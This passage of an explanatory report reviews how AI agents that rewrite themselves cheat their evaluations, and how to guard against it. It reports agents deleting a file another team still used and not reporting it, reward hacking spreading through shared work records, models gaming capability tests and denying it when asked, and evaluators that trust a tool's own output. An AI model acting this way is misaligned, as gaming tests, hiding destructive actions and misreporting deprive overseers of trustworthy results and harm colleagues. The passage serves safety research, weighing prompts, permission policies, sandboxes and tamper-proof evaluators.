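Gray Swan also counts behavior other than tampering with a score. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a shared store of build files. One agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. The task looked complete, just as a scaffold change can look successful if the gate checks only the final result.

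Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many rounds of self-modification. Suppose an agent writes 20 new versions of itself, and each has the same independent chance of passing its test by cheating. The chance that at least one version cheats is 15% at a rate of 0.8%, 57% at 4.1%, and practically 100% at 62.8%. A gate that keeps the highest-scoring version would then tend to choose one that cheated. These figures are only illustrative, because Gray Swan did not test agents that rewrite their scaffolds, and its scenarios may offer more opportunities to cheat than ordinary work does.

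New tasks expose hard-coded answers, but a trick that exploits a weakness in the scoring program will still work if the same program scores the new tasks.

The records that agents learn from can also spread cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents that shared a record of one another's work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty).

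Vaid's agents did not edit their scaffolds, but many self-modifying systems work from similar records, such as RRSI's list of rejected edits. If Vaid's results carry over, an agent could copy a rejected cheat from such a list. Removing the cheat from the record might be safer than labelling it.

Developers cannot rely on the agent to report its own cheating either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports finding cheating in all its capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

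### Safeguards tested and safeguards proposed

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model how to behave. Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) tested this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and with four models a prompt made cheating more common. The sentences added in Shao and colleagues' experiments also improved safety, but did not restore it to its original level.

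Permissions do not depend on the model's cooperation. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* (Dang), a security vendor describes telling five leading models to cheat and then checking each tool call against one fixed policy. The policy cut successful cheats by about 79%. The vendor has an interest in this result, and about a fifth of the cheats still succeeded, but the test was demanding because the models had been told to cheat. Replit's separation of its databases applies the same principle to a whole environment. Felendler and colleagues recommend a list of approved capabilities for generated programs, though they did not measure the effect of such a list by itself.

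Isolation is already common in research. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and little network access, and did not use the resulting agents in real development work. These precautions limit the damage an experiment can do, but the study did not compare runs with and without them. Felendler and colleagues' attacks succeeded with operations that a sandbox permits, so sandboxing does not prevent them.

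Keeping the evaluator outside the agent's reach should prevent the agent from rewriting its own test. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work they have not tested, a part of the system that the agent cannot modify and that could evaluate and halt the rest. The agent must also be unable to alter the evidence that the evaluator uses. The saved `migrate` tool ends by running the tests and returning the failures, so an evaluator that relied on its return value would accept whatever the tool reported. The evaluator should run the tests itself, from a copy that the agent cannot edit. The agent could still pass by exploiting a weakness in the tests, so somebody has to examine how it got its score.

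In Shao and colleagues' study, too, retesting saved tools is only a proposal. They suggest scanning a tool for security flaws before the agent saves it, then having a model judge whether it is safe each time the agent uses it in a new context. The second check matters because many of the failures they found involved a sound tool used in the wrong setting. But it would add a model query to each use in a new context, which reduces the benefit of reusing a saved tool. A team could reduce the number of queries by checking only tools that delete files, handle personal data or use the network.

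People also need a way to remove a bad tool completely. MOSS can restore an earlier version of the agent, but somebody has to know which version came before the flaw. *SkillJack* (2026) points out that deleting the record of a bad session can leave the skill learned from it in place if the agent stores the two separately. The scaffold would therefore have to record which sessions contributed to each tool, so that anyone who finds a bad session can trace every tool that came from it.
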